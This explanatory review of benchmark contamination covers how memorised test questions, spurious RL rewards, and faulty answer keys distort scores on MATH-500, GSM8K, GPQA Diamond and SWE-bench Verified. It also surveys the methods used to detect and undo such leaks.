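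On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it was given the complete problems or only the first 40% of each. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly when given the complete problems and none when given only the first 60% of each. This makes it more likely that memorised problems contributed to the gap between the 2024 and 2025 scores of LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B, which were both trained from this model.

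A low completion rate does not show that a model is free of contamination. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, but Qwen3-8B, which Qwen trained further from that base model, completed only 5.8%. Both models share the base model's training data, and the later training probably made Qwen3-8B less likely to continue a text word for word. The test is therefore most useful on base models, but many commercial models are available only in their chat versions.

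### Random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic

If random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers, they should fail on problems the model has never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and combines them in 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One of the five-step problems is

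45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

and its answer is 8586.00036544592.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it almost no feedback. The correct reward in this experiment shrinks with the error instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 scores about 0.75 and an answer of 110 scores 0.45.

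Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, then tested it on 300 others of each kind. With correct rewards, its results improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, or rewards for common wrong answers, training was unstable, and any gains were small on five-step problems and mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. When correct answers earned the lowest rewards, performance collapsed.

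So random rewards don't make this model better at mathematics in general. The experiment is weaker evidence that the gain on MATH-500 came from memory, because RandomCalculation is a different kind of test as well as a new one. Its problems require long, exact arithmetic but no choice of method, so a useful habit of setting up solutions would not help much more than memorized answers would.

New competition problems are a closer match. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, all rewards except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct rewards did clearly better there, so the newer exam's difficulty alone doesn't explain the smaller gains. This pattern fits memorisation, though Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer problems are also less like those Qwen learned its habits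 from. Gains of a few points are uncertain because each exam has only 30 problems and scores vary between seeds, as described earlier.

### What random rewards amplify

Shao et al. and Wu et al. largely agree on how random rewards can change a model. Both used GRPO, a training method that gives each answer a score of (r − r̄)/σ, where r is the answer's reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same problem. The score determines whether training pushes the probabilities of that answer's tokens up or down, and how strongly. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average.

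But GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits how far each update can go. In these experiments, the limits were 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. Training on a token above the upper limit can lower its probability but not raise it further, and training on a token below the lower limit can only raise it.

Clipping favours tokens that are already likely. If a token has a probability of 85%, its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore never pulls its probability down, but does push it back up if it falls below 68%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

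When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Results varied widely with the training seed, and some runs still reached high scores by chance.

The two groups disagree about what the clipping amplifies. Shao and colleagues' main example is the habit of reasoning in Python. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also brought out the habit without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

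Shao and colleagues give an example that memorised answers can't easily explain. A MATH-500 problem asks for 999 in base six, which is 4343. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a suitable program but gave the program's output as 4323. When the researchers changed the number to 998, 1000 or 100, the model wrote similar code and got all three right. When they described the same task in different words, it stopped using code. The model had apparently learned a method for this kind of problem, but the familiar wording triggered it.

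Code is only one of the habits that training can bring out. Shao and colleagues repeated the training but gave each reward only to answers without Python. Rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Rewarding answers that avoided repetition also raised the score.

Wu and colleagues argue that the amplified behaviour is recall of memorised answers. Before training, the model already gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, as one would expect if it had memorised them. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much wording the model's answers shared before and after it was trained with random rewards. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. This overlap is weaker evidence, because solutions to textbook problems may be more alike than long calculations even without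 memorisation.

Both explanations could be partly right. Some of Qwen's continuations of partial problems contained Python as well as the correct answer, so the model may have learned both the habit of writing Python and the answers from the same web pages.

### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. As training with wrong rewards went on, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose.

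Yan and colleagues traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 and built a detector that reads layer 19 and estimates whether a problem is likely to trigger recall. When the detector flags a problem, their software halves the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. They tried this on 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The detector flagged 79 of them, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector didn't flag any of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems.

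This is direct evidence that some of the new correct answers depend on recall, but 109 of the 128 stayed correct. Recall might also use other parts of the network, or many of those answers might have come from better formatting and habits. The scores on the newer tests couldn't change because the software never intervened there.

The paper's method for identifying leaked problems is also questionable. It treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems the model solved because of better formatting. In one experiment, the untrained model already got 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems right. Yan and colleagues also count MinervaMath, a set of 272 problems, as contaminated. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed only 0.4% of those problems when given the first 60% of each.

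*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are, an explanation that does not rely on contamination. To rule out contamination, the paper notes that its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But that doesn't address Wu and colleagues' concern, which is about the test problems.

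Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. They had left the mechanism open in the first version, but in the new abstract they give clipping as the explanation and warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in ability.

### Gains in other families and on newer tests

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) also challenged the contamination account in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They rewarded readable formatting and moderate length, without checking whether the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for training on correct answers. The paper also reports considerable gains on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, and the method worked with clipping turned off.

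It also worked on other families. OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on mathematical text, rose from 31.0% to 64.6% on MATH-500, the same score as with correct rewards. Mathstral-7B, from Mistral, rose from 51.4% to 62.8%.

These results show that a model can gain a lot without being told which answers are correct and without having memorised the test. They don't show that random rewards would do the same, because a reward for finishing in a readable form at a sensible length carries useful information. Such a reward should help on any test where the model often fails to finish that way.

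Some starting scores were probably too low again, because Xin and colleagues used Qwen's mathematics template for every model, including those from other developers. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started at 1.0% on MATH-500 and reached 25.8%, more than the 22.4% it reached with correct rewards. A model that starts at 1.0% is probably mishandling the prompt, and much of its gain may come from learning to handle it.

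### What a result from one model family can show

Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods on ten models. One method trains a model on the test questions without their answers and rewards it for giving its most common answer. The other trains it on a single solved example. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve models from other families.

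A result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone can show that a method raises this model's score on a particular test with a particular prompt. That is enough for someone who only wants to use this model on similar problems. The result does not show that the method would work on Llama. It also does not show that the method teaches reasoning, since random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points.

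A result from one model family is more informative when researchers also train the same model with random rewards and test the untrained model with the best prompt available. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a much better estimate of what the correct answers contributed than the full gain. Testing on new problems is still necessary, because correct rewards could also bring out memorised answers.

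Testing a second model family shows whether a gain carries over, but not why. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ in their exposure to MATH-500, the amount of mathematics in their training data, their use of code, and whether they had already been trained to follow instructions. Models within a family can differ too. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 answers, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Almost all of its gain came from giving up code, the opposite of what happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

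Comparing models that differ in only one respect would give better evidence of the cause. OctoThinker and Llama 3.1 come close to such a pair, because OctoThinker started as a Llama 3.1 model. OctoThinker's large gain suggests that mathematical training data matters more than model family, although that data may have included problems like those in MATH-500.

The same caution applies to a table that ranks the two families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is probably better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since it also leads on newer tests. Without templates and averaged over 16 runs, Qwen scored 9.5% on LiveMathBench to Llama's 3.25%, and 6.9% on AIME 2025 to Llama's 0.4%. Both models solve too few of these problems for the scores to show the size of the gap precisely. The 28.9-point gap on MATH-500 isn't a reliable substitute, because an unknown part of it comes from problems Qwen had already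 seen.

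## GSM8K and GPQA Diamond: how much leaked questions add to a score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, but that doesn't show how many points the leak added to its score. To measure that, researchers have to estimate what a model would have scored without the leak. They have compared scores on an old test with scores on a new, matched one. They have also trained models on leaks of a known size and searched public training data for rephrased test questions.

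The effect of a leak depends on how good the model already is. If a model can solve a share p of the questions by itself and also remembers the answers to a random share m, it scores

p + m(1 − p),

because a remembered answer only helps on a question the model would otherwise get wrong. Remembering 10% of the answers adds 5 points for a model that can solve half the questions, but only 0.5 points for one that can solve 95%.

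### GSM1k, a new test matched to GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school arithmetic problems. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to invent a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. From the remaining problems, they chose a set whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

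Several checks suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k are similarly hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, but this comparison is coarse because the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4 problems. Models from before GSM8K's release also scored about the same on both tests, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference.

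Open models were tested with greedy decoding and a standard prompt containing five solved examples from GSM8K's training questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt containing examples from elsewhere. The table shows some of their 63 models. A positive gap means the model did worse on the new test.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
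| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

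The gap between a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores has a standard error of about 2 points if the model solves half the problems and 1.2 points if it solves 90%. With the standard prompt, 17 models did worse on GSM1k by more than 1.96 standard errors, where chance would produce one or two. With the other prompt, 12 did. Only five models did so with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Command, Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B. The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-tailed and therefore half as large as they should be.

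The results for whole families are more convincing than those for most single models. Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. The choice of prompt can hide a drop. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and slightly more on GSM1k. With the other prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on GSM1k.

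With the standard prompt, the leading models of 2024 (the GPT-4 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) all scored within about 2 points of their GSM8K results on the new test, and some scored higher. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones than that their developers filtered the training data more carefully. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral probably didn't protect only its largest model from leaks.

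The formula above supports them. Phi-2's gap is what one would expect if the model had memorized about 13% of the GSM8K answers. If GPT-4o had memorized as many, its GSM8K score would rise by only 0.9 points, less than the standard error of its gap. A strong model's small gap is therefore weak evidence that its training data was free of leaked questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract labels this number r², but the main text gives it as the correlation itself.) Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-trained version assigned the highest, yet their drops were about the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma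 models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K solutions reached Math-Shepherd through the reward model. They also suggest that developers create gaps by collecting training data similar to a benchmark, or by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it. A gap between the two tests can therefore exist without leaked questions.

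### Up to 3,162 copies of a test in the training data

Deliberately adding test questions to the training data gives clearer evidence of cause, because the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, the 5,000 problems and worked solutions from which MATH-500 was drawn. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, so without a leak they could solve almost none of the problems.

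Greedy accuracy stayed near that baseline with ten copies or fewer, but jumped close to the maximum at about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion training tokens. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

Even one copy had an effect that didn't show up in the accuracy. The researchers also measured the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the reference solutions. From the models without a leak, they estimated that no amount of clean training would bring this loss below 3.59, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.7% per token. Almost all the models with a leak, including those with a single copy, got below that limit. For models trained with 316 copies, the estimated limit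 was 0.035, or 97% per token. These limits are extrapolated from five small model sizes, which is not enough to conclude that one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computing power would. But a leak clearly changes token probabilities long before it changes the score.

Later training can reverse part of the effect. Training for longer on fresh text weakened memorization of the test. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but raised the loss on the test solutions for models trained on more. The same fine-tuning usually lowered the loss on problems with changed numbers, so a contaminated model can do worse on the leaked test while getting better at new problems.

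The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to today's large models. They memorise more from each copy, but they also train on trillions of tokens, so 100 copies would be a tiny share of their data. They can already solve many of the problems without a leak, so a leak would raise their scores less.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, until August 2025, a widely used evaluation harness marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. A model that had memorised the whole test would therefore have scored only about 70% with that harness.

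### Why greedy decoding favours a memorised solution

To reproduce a memorized solution, a model has to pick the remembered token at every step. Suppose it gives that token a probability of 99% each time and a single wrong token 1%. Greedy decoding then reproduces the whole solution every time. Sampling at temperature 1.0 reproduces 100 tokens without error 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the odds in favor of the remembered token rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and the model reproduces 400 tokens without error 96% of the time.

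Sampling also causes errors in real reasoning, as it did in the chat models of 2024. But a model that can work through the problem can phrase a step differently and still reach the answer, while one that has only memorized the text has no other way to reach it once its output departs from that text.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Scores barely changed up to about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Going from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, to the level of models without a leak. With ten copies or fewer, it roughly halved the scores, though these were so close to zero that the factor is imprecise. Longer solutions lost more accuracy. After 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

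A memorised text also becomes easier to continue the further the model gets. In most of the models, −log(probability) of token number t was close to E + A·t^(−α). Here E is an error that never goes away, A is the size of the error that shrinks, and α is how fast it shrinks. Adding this up over a solution of L tokens gives the chance of reciting all of it:

P(L) ≈ exp( −E(L − 1) − A(L^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) ).

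If E is clearly above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the errors shrink so fast that the chance levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), and the model can recite a solution of any length. With A = 0.5 and α = 2, for example, it would succeed 61% of the time.

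The paper approximates the effect of temperature by dividing α by the temperature. At temperature 1.0, a model with an α of 0.8 eventually departs from the memorised solution, but at 0.5 its effective α is 1.6, so it can recite long solutions. Common settings for reasoning models give little protection against this recitation for the same reason. A temperature of 0.6 is just above the range in which the model still reproduced the memorised solutions, and a top-p of 0.95 would remove the 1% token in the example.

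### A leaked answer without a long solution

Temperature matters less when the leaked answer is short. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested this kind of leak with 2,048 new tasks, each a database query or a short Python program with one missing value. The prompt lists four possible values and a unique key but doesn't show which value belongs to the key. Singh ran the code with all four values to make sure exactly one gave the right output on every hidden test. A model that hasn't seen the right value can only guess, so it scores about 25%.

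The experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 4 31B, with two adapters for each model and type of task. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. One adapter learned the right values for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, with 64 training examples per task. Each task therefore has scores with and without the leak, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gain.

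| Model | Task | Without the leak | With the leak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

All four gains are well beyond chance. They match what we would expect if the models had memorized between 4% and 14% of the values and guessed the rest. But their size depends on the experimental setup. Singh used a single dose, so the results don't show how the gain grows with repetition. Singh also scaled down the adapters' influence by a different factor in each case. Each half of the tasks had only one adapter, so the error margins don't include variation between training runs.

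Singh didn't vary the temperature systematically either. It was 0.7 in three of the cases and 1.8 for Gemma on database queries, where the gain was largest. The model, task and adapter strength also differed, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of temperature in general, but they do show that a leak can still produce a gain at a very high temperature. The model only has to choose one of four values, so it doesn't have to keep a long text coherent. GPQA Diamond, with four options per question, is more like this than like MATH.

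Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. Renaming the tables, columns or data fields left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, however, rewording eliminated the gain. One likely reason for the difference is that every version of a LeakScale task keeps the same key, which is all a model needs to recall the value. A reworded science question has no such key, though it may keep a rare chemical name or an unusual number that lets a model recall the answer.

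### Rephrased questions in public training data

Developers usually try to remove copies of test questions before training, but rephrased versions are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. Their search covered 1% of the text from the first stage of training and all of the data from later stages. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the closest matches for each test question, and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

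Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

The 76% is less certain than the 100%. The judge checked up to 500 candidates for each problem, so if it wrongly accepted just 0.3% of them, about three quarters of the problems would falsely appear to have a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked 190 pairs by hand, the judge had accepted up to 5.5% of those that were not duplicates. They had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, a figure that false alarms affect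 much less. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many to be mistakes by the judge. The search could also have missed duplicates, especially in the 99% of the early training text that it left out.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies or rephrasings of half of each benchmark, then tested it on both halves. For ZebraLogic and MuSR, a test of drawing conclusions from short stories, the table shows results for the most effective of several kinds of rephrasing. In each pair of scores, the first is for the half the model trained on and the second is for the other half.

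| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |

Only the exact copies of MBPP produced the pattern expected from a leak, with a large gain on the copied half and almost none on the other half. On MuSR, Olmo 3 gained about 21 points on both halves, so memorizing answers can't alone explain the gain. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and Olmo 3 may have learned a good method for this kind of story from them.

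Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain did not carry over to True Detective, another test with mystery stories. That is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective before and after training, and guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. After training on rephrased MBPP problems, the model's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

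These results also show a limit of GSM1k. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will probably improve on both tests, and the gap between its scores will stay small. A matched test measures the advantage from having seen particular questions, but not from having practised that type of question. This matters when comparing the model with one that hasn't had the same practice.

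Spiesberger and colleagues then tested an amount of leakage they consider realistic. They fine-tuned three models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rephrased MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with rephrasings scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than those trained without them, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. For Olmo 3, the gain on the other half appeared only late in training, partly because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse.

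The dose may be too high for many benchmarks. The researchers derived it from MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble much ordinary code, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Although each question had only four rephrasings, MuSR questions made up 5% of the training set.

### Soofi S and the GPQA questions in its practice data

In July 2026, a similar leak affected Soofi S, an open model with 30 billion parameters from a German consortium. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues presented it in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), and published the first two versions of the report on July 10 and 13. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that the model topped benchmarks in German and English. Other people then examined the training data, which the consortium had disclosed,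 and found rephrased GPQA questions, including some from GPQA Diamond.

According to The Decoder, the consortium documented the problem in a third version of its report by July 24. The GPQA questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to teach the model the test format using rephrased practice questions from the training parts of 25 benchmarks. But GPQA has no separate training and test parts on Hugging Face, so any GPQA question in the practice data was also a test question. The dataset contained GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German.

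One leaked benchmark can have a large effect on an average. Suppose an index averages five benchmarks with equal weight, so GPQA Diamond counts for 20%, and a model leads the index by 3 points. If a leak raised the model's GPQA Diamond score by 12 points, the leak added 2.4 points to the index, or 80% of the lead. Twelve points is about 24 of the 198 questions. By the formula at the start, a model that can solve half the questions would gain that much by remembering 24% of the answers.

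Removing GPQA Diamond from the index would show how much of a model's lead depends on that benchmark, but not how much comes from the leak, because the model might also be better at science. Retraining the model without the leaked questions would show how much the leak contributed. Even then, practice questions from the other benchmarks could raise its scores on those tests compared with a model that had no such practice, as MuSR training did for Olmo 3. Such practice is common and legitimate, but it makes the scores a poorer guide to how the two models would do on unfamiliar tasks.

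The mistake is known because the consortium was open about its training data. A developer that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without anyone noticing, so known leaks are a poor guide to which developers have the cleanest data.

### How detection methods miss leaks and raise false alarms

The simplest way to find leaked questions, if the training data is available, is to search it for stretches of text that also occur in the test. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 looked for matches of 50 characters, and the one for GPT-3 looked for matches of 13 words. Spiesberger and colleagues tested such filters on duplicates they had already found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so many of the easy cases were probably gone before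 the search began. Even so, the results show that these filters miss most rephrased questions. A filter that compares English text would also miss a German translation like those in QA-base.

An evaluator who lacks the training data can check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the test text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, compared several such methods on 11 base models with known training data. They set each method to wrongly flag 5% of the datasets the model had not seen, then counted how many of the seen datasets it flagged. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how many flags would be wrong if one dataset in ten had leaked.

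| Method | What it measures | Leaked datasets caught | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average probability of the text | 12% | 79% |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely tokens | 13% | 77% |
| zlib | Probability compared with how well the text compresses | 15% | 75% |
| CoDeC | Change in probability after related texts | 70% | 39% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | Change in the top token after related texts | 89% | 34% |

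The first three methods do badly because simple or formulaic text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. CoDeC and the new method instead measure how the model's predictions of a text change when other texts from the same dataset come before it. The added texts usually help the model predict a text it has not seen, but tend to make its predictions worse if it has memorised the text. In one example, added context corrected ten predictions and spoiled one in a patent the model had not seen, but corrected two and spoiled 11 in a patent it had seen.

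Lau and colleagues' method needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It checks 16 tokens in each of 100 texts, with and without context, which takes 3,200 requests. It focuses on words that also occur in the added context, because only about one prediction in ten changes.

The method works much better for whole datasets than for single texts. It ranked a seen dataset above an unseen one 95% of the time, but a seen text above an unseen one only about 74% of the time. An evaluator could therefore learn that a benchmark has probably leaked without knowing which questions to drop. The method may also be less accurate in practice, because the unseen datasets dated from after the models' training and could differ in topic or style. These models were fairly small and old, and Lau and colleagues describe their results for leading commercial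 models as mainly exploratory.

All these tests rely on traces of the original wording, so they may miss a model trained only on a rephrased or translated version. The partial-prompt test used on Qwen2.5 has the same weakness.

An evaluator could also look for peaked outputs by sampling many answers to a question and checking whether they are nearly identical. A memorised solution should vary less than one the model works out afresh. But Song and colleagues found that training on human preferences also makes a model's answers less varied, so the check could wrongly flag a model that never saw the question. It could also miss leaks. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, even heavily memorised solutions broke down at temperature 1.0, so samples at that temperature could look varied.

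Outside testing cannot prove that a closed model has not seen a test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) therefore propose a reporting form for published scores that accepts "unknown" as an answer. They also argue that keeping a test private blocks only one of five ways to inflate a score. A model may still have read the published sources behind a private question, learned about an event it is supposed to predict, or practised the same type of question many times. A model with tools may also find the answer during the test. In their terms, the rephrased GPQA questions are still a direct leak, because they would not have reached the training data if nobody had published the test.

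### Undoing a leak while the model answers

If retraining is too expensive, an evaluator might try to stop the model from reproducing memorised answers during the test. Raising the temperature to 1.0 did this for MATH solutions in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models. It probably won't work as well on multiple-choice tests, since Singh's largest gain occurred at temperature 1.8. Raising the temperature also lowers the scores of models that never saw the questions, and an evaluator who saw only the drop might mistake it for evidence of a leak.

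Rewording the questions does less harm to the score of a model that hasn't trained on them, as long as the new version is equally hard. Rewording removed the whole gain from leaked questions in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but almost none of it in Singh's, where the average gain was 6.3 points both before and after. It would also not remove Olmo 3's gain on MuSR questions it had never trained on.

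Yan and colleagues took a more targeted approach with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weakening the parts of the network that seem to recall answers. But nobody knows how many of the suspect MATH-500 problems the model should have got wrong afterwards, because there is no copy of the model trained on the same data without the test.

By planting a leak, an evaluator can test a remedy on two models that are identical except that one has the leak. A good remedy lowers the leaked model's score to that of the clean model and leaves the clean model's score unchanged. By this standard, temperature 1.0 only partly succeeded on MATH, because it removed the effect of the leak but also roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few or no copies of the test.

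## SWE-bench Verified: a standard coding test that OpenAI stopped reporting

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of how well models repair software. Some of its questions had leaked, which tends to raise scores, and some had faulty answer keys, which tends to lower them.

Each SWE-bench task starts from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and must write a patch, or change to the code. The test harness then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The rest check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

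The original benchmark, from 2023, drew on 12 Python projects whose code and bug fixes are public. Every later copy of a project contains the corrected code, and release notes often describe the change. A developer that trains on public code can therefore include the answers in a model's training data without downloading the benchmark.

Some of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had 1,699 of them reviewed by three engineers each and kept 500. OpenAI presented this set in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 13, 2024), and it became a standard part of model announcements. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

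### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%.

In 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, because they required a detail of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original developers had fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three. Seven more tasks had other faults.

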